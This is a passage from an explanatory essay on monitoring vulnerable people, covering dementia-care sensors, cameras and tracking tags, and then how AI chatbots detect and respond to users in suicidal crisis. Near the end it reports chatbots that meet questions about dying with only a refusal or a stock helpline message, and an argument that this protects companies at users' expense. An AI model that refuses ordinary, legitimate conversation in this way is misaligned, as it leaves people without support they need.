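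Parts of their argument are too optimistic. They conclude that sensors raise no real problem of harm in clinical practice, because staff presumably won't use the information harmfully. The fictional case of Mr Jenkins, whose distress led staff to move his tracker to his ankle, shows how well-meaning people can use it harmfully. The researchers also think it is justifiable to assume that older patients would accept having sensor data stored for their health, partly because people who grew up without the internet may worry less about data privacy. But a lack of worry doesn't show that patients would agree if they have never thought about where their data go.

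The case for a bed sensor is also weaker at home than on a ward, where a nurse may reach the patient before he falls. A daughter who lives forty minutes away can find out that her father has got up, but she can't get there in time to prevent a fall.

### What residents, relatives and staff want

In 2014 the British care home company HC-One asked people whether they supported visible cameras in its homes. According to *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (Mulvenna, Hutton and colleagues, 2017), 87% of relatives did, compared with 63% of staff and 47% of residents. A home that consulted only relatives would overestimate how many residents supported cameras.

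Mulvenna and colleagues' own study has the same weakness. They showed a short film about home cameras to 24 people at two workshops in Northern Ireland, then gave them a questionnaire. About nine in ten liked the idea of a camera in the home of someone with dementia who lives alone, but only two of the 24 had dementia. One woman wanted a camera partly because her mother "won't wear a telecare bracelet", but her mother might well have refused the camera too. Another participant would accept a camera in the hallway, but thought one in a bedroom or living room took away a person's human rights.

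For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany, using short comic strips to explain each device. Many liked the idea of a GPS bracelet because it could let people with dementia go out alone, but they firmly rejected permanent tracking. Some people with dementia would accept less safety to keep their privacy, while some relatives had the opposite priority.

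One man with dementia, whom the researchers call Mr Schwarz, explained what he would lose by wearing a tracking bracelet. If someone keeps going to the lake after being told not to, he said, the family will always know and will reproach him afterwards. For him, privacy meant not having to account for every walk. A bracelet that sends a signal only when the wearer leaves an agreed area would protect some of that freedom, provided the area includes the lake.

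The interviewees were more critical of a camera that reads emotions, which would send the carer no pictures, only warnings and advice when the person seemed about to become angry. One relative welcomed this because the effects of a quarrel last long after it ends. But many others, including relatives, thought people with dementia have a right to be in a bad mood. Most of the interviewees with dementia had never used any of these devices, and several refused them for now but could imagine accepting them later. Their answers therefore don't amount to advance consent, but they are a reason to ask again.

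Professionals see much the same conflict. In 2011 the Dutch researcher Alistair Niemeijer and colleagues asked care professionals and ethicists to describe the ideal use of surveillance technology in residential dementia care. The participants suggested statements, ranked them and sorted them into groups, and a computer mapped the results. The conflict between freedom and safety appeared throughout. The method shows which ideas experts connect, but not how residents experience a device, because no residents took part.

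Niemeijer's team later spent time in Dutch residential homes and found residents ambivalent about the technology. Some used it to explore places they couldn't reach before, though some of them got lost. Others felt it marked them out as different, or disliked being watched.

Managers may also use monitors to check on care workers. Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’*, studied three dementia care homes in northern England through 175 hours of observation and interviews with 24 staff, nine relatives and three residents. The managers of one home had put sensors on bedroom doors to find out whether night staff were checking on residents, and deliberately didn't tell the staff beforehand. One night worker came to accept the sensors but thought the managers should have told her. At the other two homes, some staff suspected that the technology was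 tracking them, even though senior staff said it wasn't.

The same records can protect staff. When somebody accused one of these homes of leaving an alert unanswered for 20 minutes, the deputy manager could show that a worker had responded within four. The managers there still opposed video, mainly for the residents' sake. They preferred a culture in which staff report poor care themselves.

### Whether monitoring prevents harm

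A fall detector can't prevent the fall it detects. Its most obvious benefit is faster help, which could save a life. People who lie on the floor for over an hour are about 50% more likely to die in the following six months, according to research cited in *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025). Some of that difference probably arises because frail people are both less able to get up and more likely to die. One Turkish study found that sensors brought help sooner, but it had only 13 residents in each group.

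*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 33 studies from hospitals and care homes, 20 of them on fall detection systems. Acceptance of these systems was high, but they didn't consistently reduce falls or injuries. One trial found 44% fewer injurious falls with monitoring and another found 60% more, and chance could explain both results. Only five of the studies were randomised trials of detection systems, and four of those had a high risk of bias.

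Sawadogo and colleagues' trial in three French nursing homes had the most favorable results for cameras. Their system watched bedrooms from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m., sent staff an alert and a still image after a fall, and switched off when staff entered and registered their presence. A doctor could see the recorded images only if a committee agreed they were needed to understand the fall. Staff could then change the resident's care to prevent another fall. Over a year, residents with cameras averaged 0.24 serious falls each, compared with 0.49 for those without.

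This effect may be smaller than it appears. Everyone knew who had a camera, and the researchers suspect that staff who distrusted the system recorded falls more carefully in the group without cameras. The averages also include all 213 people who entered the trial, although 31 of the 104 with cameras and 18 of the 109 without dropped out, mostly because they died. People who left early had less time to fall during the trial, so the higher dropout rate in the camera group makes the cameras look more effective.

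The timing of the falls is also odd, because most of the difference between the groups arose in the morning and afternoon, when the night-time cameras were off. Residents with cameras had 47 falls in those hours, compared with 90 in the other group. At night they had 58, compared with 76. Better care plans might have helped residents during the day as well, but differences in reporting or between the groups could produce the same pattern.

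*Watching without walls*, a 2026 review of 25 studies, found that one hospital technician typically watches ten to twelve patients at once by video. Well-run programmes reported between 25% and 79% fewer falls, but only four of the ten studies that measured injuries found a significant reduction in them. Most studies compared falls before and after the hospital introduced the cameras, so other changes on the ward could explain part of the improvement. The review also found that the benefits depended on the staff and procedures around the technology.

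Much less is known about fall technology for people with dementia. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the evidence is still limited. This gap is serious because people with dementia are more likely to fall than other older people and less able to consent to monitoring.

Families often buy a monitor in the hope of keeping a parent at home. The English ATTILA trial tested this over two years by measuring how long people with dementia stayed out of institutional care (*Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*). One group received devices and response services chosen after an assessment. The other received only basic equipment, such as an unmonitored smoke alarm, a key safe and a pendant alarm (*The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*). The fuller package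 didn't significantly delay the move into care. It also didn't significantly reduce family carers' burden, anxiety or depression over the first six months.

The result suggests that a few simple devices may achieve much of what a larger system does, which matters for the necessity step of the proportionality test. It doesn't show that monitoring is useless, because the control group had some equipment too. The result also casts doubt on the promise of peace of mind. Some carers in Löbe and Petersen's study expected relief, but others feared having to be constantly alert.

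Claims about hospital admissions need better evidence. An executive at Care Daily, which sells AI monitoring software, told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that the company's data can predict when someone is about to need hospital treatment. Even an accurate prediction prevents an admission only if somebody can treat the problem in time. Trials would have to compare admissions with and without the system and count unnecessary trips to hospital after false warnings.

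### Dignity of risk

Many people in these studies are willing to accept some danger in return for freedom. "Dignity of risk" is the idea that respecting people includes letting them take reasonable risks for things they care about. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, popularised the phrase in 1972. He argued that carers who remove every danger also take away ordinary experiences and the chance to learn, and wrote of a "dehumanizing indignity in safety". The idea also applies to people with dementia, because a walk by the sea is no less valuable to someone who can no longer manage their money.

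The strongest argument for monitoring is that a location tag may replace a locked door. Suppose a 77-year-old former ferry captain with moderate dementia walks to the harbour every morning. He has got lost twice, and the second time the police found him after dark. His family could lock the door, go with him, track him all day, or give him a tag that alerts them only if he leaves his usual route or isn't home by noon.

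The limited tag is much less intrusive than the lock, and it doesn't report an ordinary walk. If his daughter can walk with him and he enjoys her company, that may be better still. But if she can only come on Saturdays, relying on her would keep him indoors for the rest of the week.

Aarhus University, which has a research project on surveillance in dementia care, cites a count of 193 people with dementia whose disappearance Danish media reported between 2019 and 2021. Twenty-five of them died. The death rate among all people with dementia who get lost is probably much lower, because newspapers rarely report cases in which a neighbour brings someone home after ten minutes. A tag could help rescuers find someone who is lost, but it can't stop that person from falling into water.

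His family can respect his dignity of risk without accepting every danger. They might let him go on a calm day and persuade him to stay at home when the quay is icy. What he gets from the walk matters too. If he goes to watch the boats and talks about them all afternoon, that is a good reason to accept some risk. If he sets out every morning in distress to look for a ferry that stopped running years ago, the walk may do him less good, and somebody should go with him.

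The idea is also easy to misuse. If a woman in an understaffed care home rings for help, nobody comes, and she falls on the way to the toilet, the home might describe the fall as a risk she chose. But the home neglected her, and she wasn't taking a risk for the sake of anything she valued.

Tagging residents doesn't always lead staff to unlock doors. *Factors Affecting the Implementation, Use, and Adoption of Real-Time Location System Technology* found that care providers regard surveillance as a measure to try before physical restraint. That supports the argument for tags, but a study cited in *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* found no significant relationship between surveillance technology and the use of restraints. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* found little evidence that tracking gives residents more freedom, and warns that it may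 be used on top of locked doors and restraints. In the Dutch homes that Niemeijer's team visited, staff often kept residents close by even though they could track them, and preferred locked doors at night.

Before their father starts wearing a tracking tag, a family should ask what the care home will let him do that it doesn't allow now. If it will unlock the garden or let him walk to the shop, the tag replaces a greater restriction. If nothing will change, he will be tracked as well as locked in, and the tag can't be justified as giving him more freedom.

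### When watching replaces company

A monitor that gives someone more freedom may still leave them lonelier. In *IoT/Sensor-Based Infrastructures Promoting a Sense of Home, Independent Living, Comfort and Wellness*, participants welcomed bed and activity sensors, and would accept door sensors if these let people move around freely. But all of them worried that the technology might reduce human contact and worsen care.

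Less contact with staff is sometimes better for residents. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* describes "virtual bed checks", in which staff use a bed sensor to check whether a resident is in bed and what their vital signs are. Swedish nursing homes have used cameras for the same purpose, according to *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*. A resident who sleeps badly may be glad that nobody opens his door at night, but he loses more if the sensor also replaces the care worker who brings him tea in the morning and asks how he slept.

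Defenders of monitoring argue that it gives carers more time with the people they look after. A nurse who no longer has to check twelve sleeping residents could sit with one who is frightened. But a manager could instead use the time saved to employ fewer nurses. A care home should therefore decide in advance what staff will do with that time, and check later whether residents get as much company as before. Similarly, a daughter whose app tells her that her father has slept and had breakfast can still ring him and talk about something else.

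The managers of one home in Hall and colleagues' study doubted that expensive technology was the best way to improve care. They had wanted to extend their location system to the rest of the building and the garden but couldn't afford to, so an alert sounded repeatedly whenever residents walked out of range. The home's manager preferred to look for "innovation through people".

### Misused cameras and unanswered alarms

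A camera meant to protect someone can let a stranger see into their bedroom. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees watch customers' private videos and failing to protect accounts from hackers. According to the complaint, a hacker used a camera to threaten an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility and make sexual remarks to her. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case. A radar unit would have shown the hacker much less, which is another reason to prefer the least revealing device that works.

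Alarms also fail, sometimes because the signal never reaches anyone. In December 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined Virgin Media over its treatment of customers with emergency alarms. While replacing old phone lines with digital ones, the company disconnected some customers who hadn't responded to its messages about the change. While they were disconnected, their alarms couldn't reach a monitoring centre. Old or confused people are especially likely to ignore such messages, so the company's procedure put the people who most needed the line at risk.

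In other cases the alarm works but nobody helps. A care worker told Hall and colleagues about a previous employer that set time limits for answering alerts. If an alert sounded while staff were busy with another resident, they would go to the other room, turn it off, and return to the first resident. The record would show a quick response even though the person who called was still waiting. Similarly, a clinical lead said that location data can prove that a worker entered a room but not that she turned a patient to prevent bedsores.

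A home that judges staff by response times gives them a reason to silence alarms. It would do better to record when the resident received help, and to check some of the records by asking residents or watching staff at work. If staff regularly can't keep up, the home needs more staff or fewer unnecessary alerts, and adding sensors would make the problem worse.

### Laws on cameras and liberty

Some American states have laws on cameras in nursing homes. Since 2016, Illinois has let residents put a camera in their own room at their own expense. Any roommate must agree, and there must be signs about the recording. If a doctor finds that the resident can't understand what the monitoring means, a relative or another representative may consent instead, but only if the resident hasn't objected. That last condition gives legal force to the kind of dissent that Mr Jenkins's care home ignored.

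Hall and colleagues point out that notices help care workers less, because these workers have to go wherever a resident needs care. They add that Britain's care regulator publishes detailed information about monitoring but repeatedly recommends that homes seek legal advice.

Residents also have limited choice. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* describes some homes that install sensors in every room and leave residents to opt out. Places can be so scarce that a family may have no realistic chance of choosing a home without sensors. A legal requirement for consent gives residents little protection if they would lose their room by refusing.

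Other laws protect a person's liberty. In the 2014 Cheshire West case, which concerned three people with learning disabilities, the UK Supreme Court held that people who can't consent to their living arrangements are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and are not free to leave. This applies even if they seem content and the place is pleasant, because, as Lady Hale wrote, "a gilded cage is still a cage". The ruling remains controversial, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court heard arguments for narrowing it.

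A care home in England or Wales can lawfully deprive a resident of liberty, but a relative's consent is not enough to authorise it. An independent assessor must consider whether the arrangement is in the resident's best interests, necessary to prevent harm, and proportionate to the danger.

A location tag can count for or against a care home under this test. If the ferry captain lived in one and could go to the harbour whenever he liked, with staff looking for him only when he was late, the tag would help show that he was free to leave. If it alerted staff every time he reached the gate and they always brought him back, it would confine him much as a lock would.

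## How sure an assistant must be before it acts

When an alarm sounds in a care home, somebody can usually walk down the corridor and look. A chatbot company or a daughter who lives forty minutes away can't do that, so they have to judge whether the alert is likely enough to be true for the action they are considering.

Three measures describe how often a detector is right:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people at risk whom the detector flags.
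- **Specificity** is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are true alarms.

When the daughter gets an alert on her phone, she most needs to know how likely it is that the danger is real. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the danger is as well as on the detector.

### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

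Suppose a company scans the conversations of a million users in a week and 0.15% of those users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, both invented for this example.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
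| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in eight is right. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not at risk, but those people outnumber the people at risk by 666 to one.

With a specificity of 99.9%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly six in ten alerts would be right. The share of people at risk matters just as much. In a clinic where 10% of patients are at risk, more than nine in ten of the original detector's alerts would be right, so a company can't assume that a detector that works well in a clinic will work well in a general chatbot.

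The chance of a false alarm also depends on what the detector scores. If it scores single messages with a specificity of 99.9%, a user who is never at risk has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 messages, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a crime novelist might set off dozens of false alarms while most users set off none.

An alarm in this example counts as true if the person has written about suicide, whether or not they would have died without help. Talk of suicide is a poor predictor of death. *Clinical Prediction of Suicide and Undetermined Death* examined the case records of people with substance problems who had died. The records mentioned suicidal thoughts for only 36% of those who killed themselves, and for 16% of those who died in other ways. Clinicians' assessments do little better. According to the meta-analyses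 cited in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, 95% of patients rated high risk never die by suicide, and nearly half of all patients who do die by suicide had been rated low risk.

### The action threshold

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Take the man in the middle of a tax audit who types "I just want this to be over". Let *p* be the probability that he is at risk. If he is, an intervention gains *B*, and if he isn't, it costs *C*. The expected gain is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so the assistant should act when

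*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which the intervention is justified. If *B* is twenty times *C*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. An alert with a one-in-eight chance of being right, or 12.5%, is well above that threshold.

The threshold differs for each intervention because the gains and costs differ. The ratios in this table are invented, but their order is plausible.

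| Intervention | Gain if the alarm is true, for each unit of cost if it is false | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether he is thinking about suicide | 200 | 0.5% |
| Message a contact he chose | 20 | 5% |
| Message a relative he didn't choose | 5 | 17% |
| Send the police | 2 | 33% |

If the alert is wrong, a question takes a few seconds of his time, and a lonely man may even be glad that somebody asked, but a police visit could frighten his children and make his neighbours gossip. On these figures, the one-in-eight alert justifies the question and the message to a chosen contact, but neither of the other two actions.

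*B* and *C* should measure the difference an intervention makes compared with the next milder option. If a question and a call from his sister would get him most of the help he needs, calling the police would add little benefit, so the threshold for calling them rises. This comparison builds the necessity step of the proportionality test into the calculation.

The man's answer to the assistant's question also changes the probability. Suppose half of the people at risk admit it when the assistant asks, and 5% of the others also say yes, perhaps because they misread the question. If the man says yes, the probability rises from 12.5% to about 59%. If he says no, it falls to about 7%, which is still above the 5% threshold for messaging his chosen contact because half of the people at risk don't admit it. An explanation such as "I mean the audit" should lower the probability much further than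 a bare "no".

The formula leaves out the harm that some interventions do to people who are truly at risk. A suicidal man may panic when police arrive, or never confide in anyone again. If the average harm to people at risk is *H*, the threshold becomes *C*/(*B* − *H* + *C*). For the police visit in the table, a harm half as large as the benefit raises the threshold from 33% to 50%. If the harm equals or exceeds the benefit, even certainty that he is at risk doesn't justify the visit. A more accurate detector wouldn't help then, and the company would need a better intervention. Evidence is needed to determine whether real police visits and hospital stays do that much harm.

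A company should also use the threshold to set the detector's cut-off. A more cautious setting, with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would find 60 more of the 1,500 people at risk, but it would add 39,940 false alarms, or about 666 for each extra person found. If *B* is twenty times *C*, those extra alerts would do far more harm than good, enough to make the whole system worse than sending no alerts.

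Medical researchers call this kind of comparison decision curve analysis. It weights the false alarms by *C*/*B*, subtracts them from the true alarms, and repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds. Iorfino, Ho and colleagues (2020) used it in *Predicting self-harm within six months after initial presentation* to evaluate models for 1,962 young people at Australian mental health services.

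### Predicting suicide from health records

Most research on predicting suicide uses hospital, insurance and registry records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models flagged only 45% of the people who later died by suicide, and 6% of the people flagged died by suicide. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the models flagged 46% of cases, and about 17% of their flags were correct.

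Some of the studies reported much better results because they compared people known to have harmed themselves with a comparison group that researchers selected. When half of such a sample are cases, the outcome looks far more common than it is, which inflates the positive predictive value. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

They also calculated how an algorithm of roughly this accuracy would perform in different populations. Among people who had recently left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 17% of those flagged would die by suicide within a year. In the general population, which is closer to a chatbot's users, the figure would be 0.1%. They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment, and that hospitals should instead assess the needs of everyone who comes in after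 self-harm.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. Researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models they reviewed on new data, but five of those performed well. They note the argument that services with limited resources need some assessment of risk, and that without a model, that assessment rests on a clinician's subjective judgement.

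The disagreement is partly about what happens after a flag. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of American primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if as few as 0.07% of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide, and cognitive behavioural therapy if 0.2% would. The 6% that Spittal and colleagues found is far higher. A clinic may therefore be able to use a model to choose whom to ring even if the model is much too weak to justify detaining anyone.

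Spittal and colleagues reply that such a system still misses more than half of the people who will die, many of whom would have benefited from the same help. An AI company may also lose a good deal of trust if it calls someone whose messages it has been reading, whereas a call from one's own clinic is fairly ordinary. A cost-effectiveness study of primary care doesn't measure that loss.

The action threshold also requires accurate risk estimates: about 5% of people given a predicted risk of 5% should go on to self-harm or die by suicide. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked this for only 15 of the 167 models. For 41 models, developers had added or removed cases to make self-harm or suicide less rare in the data, but they corrected the resulting estimates for only one. An assistant that relied on such a model's uncorrected scores could act far too often.

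### Detecting a crisis in a conversation

Detecting that someone is talking about suicide is easier than predicting a death, and its published accuracy is much higher. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. If 2% of messages came from people in crisis, about 72% of its alerts would be right.

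The test was fairly easy, though. About nine in ten of the crisis messages were explicit, and the non-crisis messages were about matters like appointments, insurance and diet, which few people would mistake for a crisis. On 794 messages from another dataset, specificity fell to 85.9%. At that specificity, if 2% of messages came from people in crisis, only about one alert in eight would be correct. OpenAI's general moderation tool made almost no false alarms on the simulated messages but missed 58% of the crises.

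Tests on real conversations are rarer. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's ratings, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used to check conversations had flagged all six, plus five others, which gives a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

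With only six true cases, the real sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. Ash's users are also more likely to be in distress than people who want help with a spreadsheet. If only 0.15% of conversations involved such a risk, about 15% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

An assistant also needs to judge how serious the danger is, because its possible responses range from asking a question to making an emergency call. Experts often disagree about how serious it is. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians rating the same simulated conversation chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus 77.5% of the time. A consensus smooths out individual errors, which makes it easier to match than another individual's rating, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge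 than a clinician.

Agreement is higher on simpler or better-defined questions. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate 3,000 chatbot messages. On a yes-or-no flag for a crisis, the models' agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they tended to flag more than a psychologist did. But when the models judged how well the chatbot had handled a crisis, Google's marked 9.7% of the responses as failures and Anthropic's marked 30.8%. A company that uses one model to grade its chatbot's safety could get a very different result with another.

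In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) also assessed whether chatbots responded safely, using 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among clinicians was 0.77 on the same kind of scale, and a language model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. This is encouraging for testing chatbots, but it doesn't show that a model can identify users in danger.

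Agreement with clinicians doesn't prove accuracy. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of predicting suicide plans in which GPT-4 found 62% of the cases and clinicians found 53%. The clinicians' positive predictions were right more often, 70% of the time versus 60%. Which did better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

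### Fall detectors in real homes

A fall detector makes a judgement every few seconds or minutes, so even a small error rate produces frequent false alarms. A device that makes 120 judgements an hour and is wrong about 4.5% of them will raise more than five false alarms an hour. One of the methods tested on real falls in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* had about this error rate, with a specificity of 95.5%. The most promising method detected over 80% of falls but raised a false alarm every two hours.

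Other studies had better results, though with very few people.

| Who wore the detector | False alarms | Real falls |
|---|---|---|
| Three people with leg amputations, at home for 2 to 7 days | 1.0, 1.1 and 4.6 a day | None |
| Nine residents of a long-term care home, 214 hours in total | 10 | One, which the system detected |
| Five young adults, about 29 hours in total | None | None reported |

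*Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* describes the people with amputations, who carried a phone that ran the software. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* covers the other two groups, young adults and people in a care home. The system's perfect score with young adults would have been a poor guide to its performance in the care home, where only one alarm in eleven was real.

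Developers often test fall detectors on volunteers who pretend to fall in a laboratory. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, report that such detectors perform poorly on real-life data. A family choosing a device should therefore ask how many false alarms it raises per week for people of the wearer's age and health, because that figure means more to them than specificity.

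If only one in eleven alarms is a real fall, the device should first ask aloud, "Did you fall?" If the person doesn't answer, the device can reasonably call a neighbour. Silence is weaker evidence of a fall if the person is deaf or takes out their hearing aids at night.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a father's fall detector raises one false alarm a day and he falls twice a year. His daughter will get about 180 false alarms for each real one, and she will probably start muting her phone during meetings.

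An alarm protects him only if the detector notices the fall and somebody responds, so a less sensitive detector can protect him better if his daughter responds to more of its alerts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a very sensitive device detects 95% of his falls, but she has come to ignore half of its alerts. She will respond to about 48% of his falls. If a less sensitive device detects 80% and she responds to nine in ten of its alerts, she will respond to 72%.

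Chatbot users can likewise learn to scroll past a helpline number that appears too often.

### What human review adds and costs

A human reviewer can often see what a classifier missed, for example that a frightening sentence is a song lyric. When ChatGPT's systems flag possible violence, trained OpenAI staff read the surrounding conversation and consider the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says this is because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. A smaller number of cases then get a deeper investigation using structured criteria.

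In the example of a million users, if reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the true ones, the share of alerts that are right rises from one in eight to more than half. That could make it reasonable to message a relative when the automated flag alone would not. But the reviewers would also dismiss about 140 people who were at risk, in addition to the 75 the detector missed.

Review also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes per alert, a service with a million users would need about 27 full-time reviewers, and one with a billion users would need about 27,000. With a specificity of 99.9%, the larger service would need fewer than 6,000. The Pulitzer Center described a "tiny group" at OpenAI, far smaller than this, that was falling behind on the work.

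In the example, human review would also mean that strangers read the private messages of nearly 10,000 people a week who were not at risk. Many of them might mind that more than an automatic question. Review also takes time, and someone who is about to act may not have an hour. So the assistant should ask its question and offer a helpline at once, and the company should use human review only to decide whether to tell somebody else.

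Nelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own filter. They recommend it as a screening tool, with people checking its alerts, because even the best models produce many false alarms when crises are rare.

### Signals that emerge over time

Some dangers show only across many messages. Suppose a user stops mentioning her friends, then asks who would look after her dog, then says she has been giving things away. If each of these signs is five times as common among people at risk as among others, and the signs are independent, together they raise the probability that she is at risk from 0.15% to about 16%. One sign alone would raise it to only about 0.7%.

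But the signals are often not independent. If she is emigrating, all three have the same innocent explanation. Ten gloomy messages after one bad day at work are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. An assistant that multiplied them as if each were new would soon become far too certain. Asking her "Are you moving?" would help more than scoring signals for another week.

Real users can also be hard to follow. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who explained a private code to Ash, in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of danger. Black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to do it. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not trigger. No system could have interpreted those later messages without the earlier explanation.

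A system that checks only the opening of a conversation will miss some emergencies, because the most urgent signs don't always come early. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested language models on increasingly long portions of Chinese group chats. The models could usually recognise a harmless chat from its first 30%, but for other kinds of chat the result depended much more on how much of the chat they received.

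Most published accuracy figures don't cover long-term use. Nelson and colleagues tested single messages, and the simulated conversations in *K-Bench* and in Bentley and colleagues' study stopped after about 20 turns. Some people confide in a chatbot for months. Following them over that time would give a company better evidence, but it would have to keep more of what they say, which makes the monitoring more intrusive.

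### Can false alarms ever outweigh a life?

These calculations may seem cold to anyone who has lost a relative to suicide. They might say that no number of awkward questions or unnecessary phone calls is as bad as one death, so a company should never accept a missed case to reduce false alarms.

Taken literally, this makes *B* infinitely larger than *C* and the action threshold zero. The company would then have to send help to all million users, which nobody wants, because 75 of those the detector didn't flag are also at risk. A more moderate version would have the company act on every alert the detector raises, but whoever sets the cut-off for alerts is already trading missed cases against false alarms.

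False alarms can also lead to deaths. An ambulance called to a man who has a tax problem, rather than a medical emergency, can't respond to someone else's heart attack. Users who fear an alert may stop confiding in the assistant, and relatives who have received twenty false alerts may not open the next one.

The objection is harder to answer when the false alarms are mild and endanger nobody. Some philosophers deny that many small harms to different people can ever add up to something worse than one person's death. We can avoid adding them up by asking what each user would choose for herself before knowing whether she will ever be in danger. In the example, she has about a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, or roughly one every two years. Most people would probably accept an unnecessary question that often to be protected in a crisis, though far fewer would accept a police visit.

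People will choose differently, and they should be able to. The nurse with bipolar disorder who wrote her own crisis plan might want her friend Tom to hear about weak signs, while the teacher who walks alone in the hills might want alerts sent only after a collapse. A company that sets a single threshold for everyone should at least publish how often its alerts are right. Its incentives are mixed, because a death may bring a lawsuit, a false alarm usually leaves it with only an annoyed customer, and reviewers have to be paid.

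Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, according to NPR, so even a fairly cautious detector should have had enough evidence to act. Lowering the threshold so that the assistant also acted on more doubtful signs from other users would not have helped her, because she needed a better response to what she had already said.

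## What the assistant says to a person in crisis

An assistant that has recognised a crisis can do a good deal before it tells anyone else. Suppose a 38-year-old chef whose partner has just left him writes at one in the morning, "Everyone would be better off without me." The assistant could respond in five ways:

- **Refuse** to discuss the subject.
- **Give a helpline number.**
- **Ask directly** whether he is thinking about killing himself.
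- **Stay with him**, listening and replying until he is calmer.
- **Help him make a safety plan**, a short list of what he will do if the urge comes back.

The assistant can combine most of these responses, but it can't refuse to discuss suicide and also keep supporting a person through a crisis. If the person asks how to kill himself, the assistant should refuse to tell him, but it can still talk with him about why he asked. If a company treats withholding methods and discussing suicide as a single decision, its assistant will either give dangerous answers or refuse to talk with him about suicide at all.

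Asking someone directly about suicide doesn't appear to give them the idea, though many people fear it could. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. None of the studies involved chatbots, but there is no obvious reason the same question would be dangerous when asked on a screen.

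A safety plan starts with the person's warning signs and things he can do alone. It then lists places and people that take his mind off suicidal urges, friends he can ask for help, professionals, and ways to make his home safer. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared such plans with usual care for suicidal patients in American veterans' emergency departments. Over the next six months, about 3% of the patients with plans showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% of the others. The hospitals weren't chosen at random, and staff also phoned the patients with plans afterwards, so the plan alone may achieve less.

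If the chef makes his plan with a chatbot, nobody will phone him next week. Talking about warning signs has given some patients urges to harm themselves, so the chatbot should keep the plan short and suggest that he go over it with a person later.

### The argument against automatic referral

Kaveladze and colleagues observe that some chatbots readily help a user who wants to feel less sad, but respond to a question about dying with only a refusal or a standard helpline message. They argue that this design protects companies from lawsuits and bad publicity at the expense of users.

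The case against a standard referral message rests mainly on what a person in crisis loses. Some people have only the chatbot to talk to at that moment. Others have already had a bad experience with the service it recommends, or can't afford it. A teenager who is talking about suicidal thoughts for the first time may take a standard message as a rejection and not try again.

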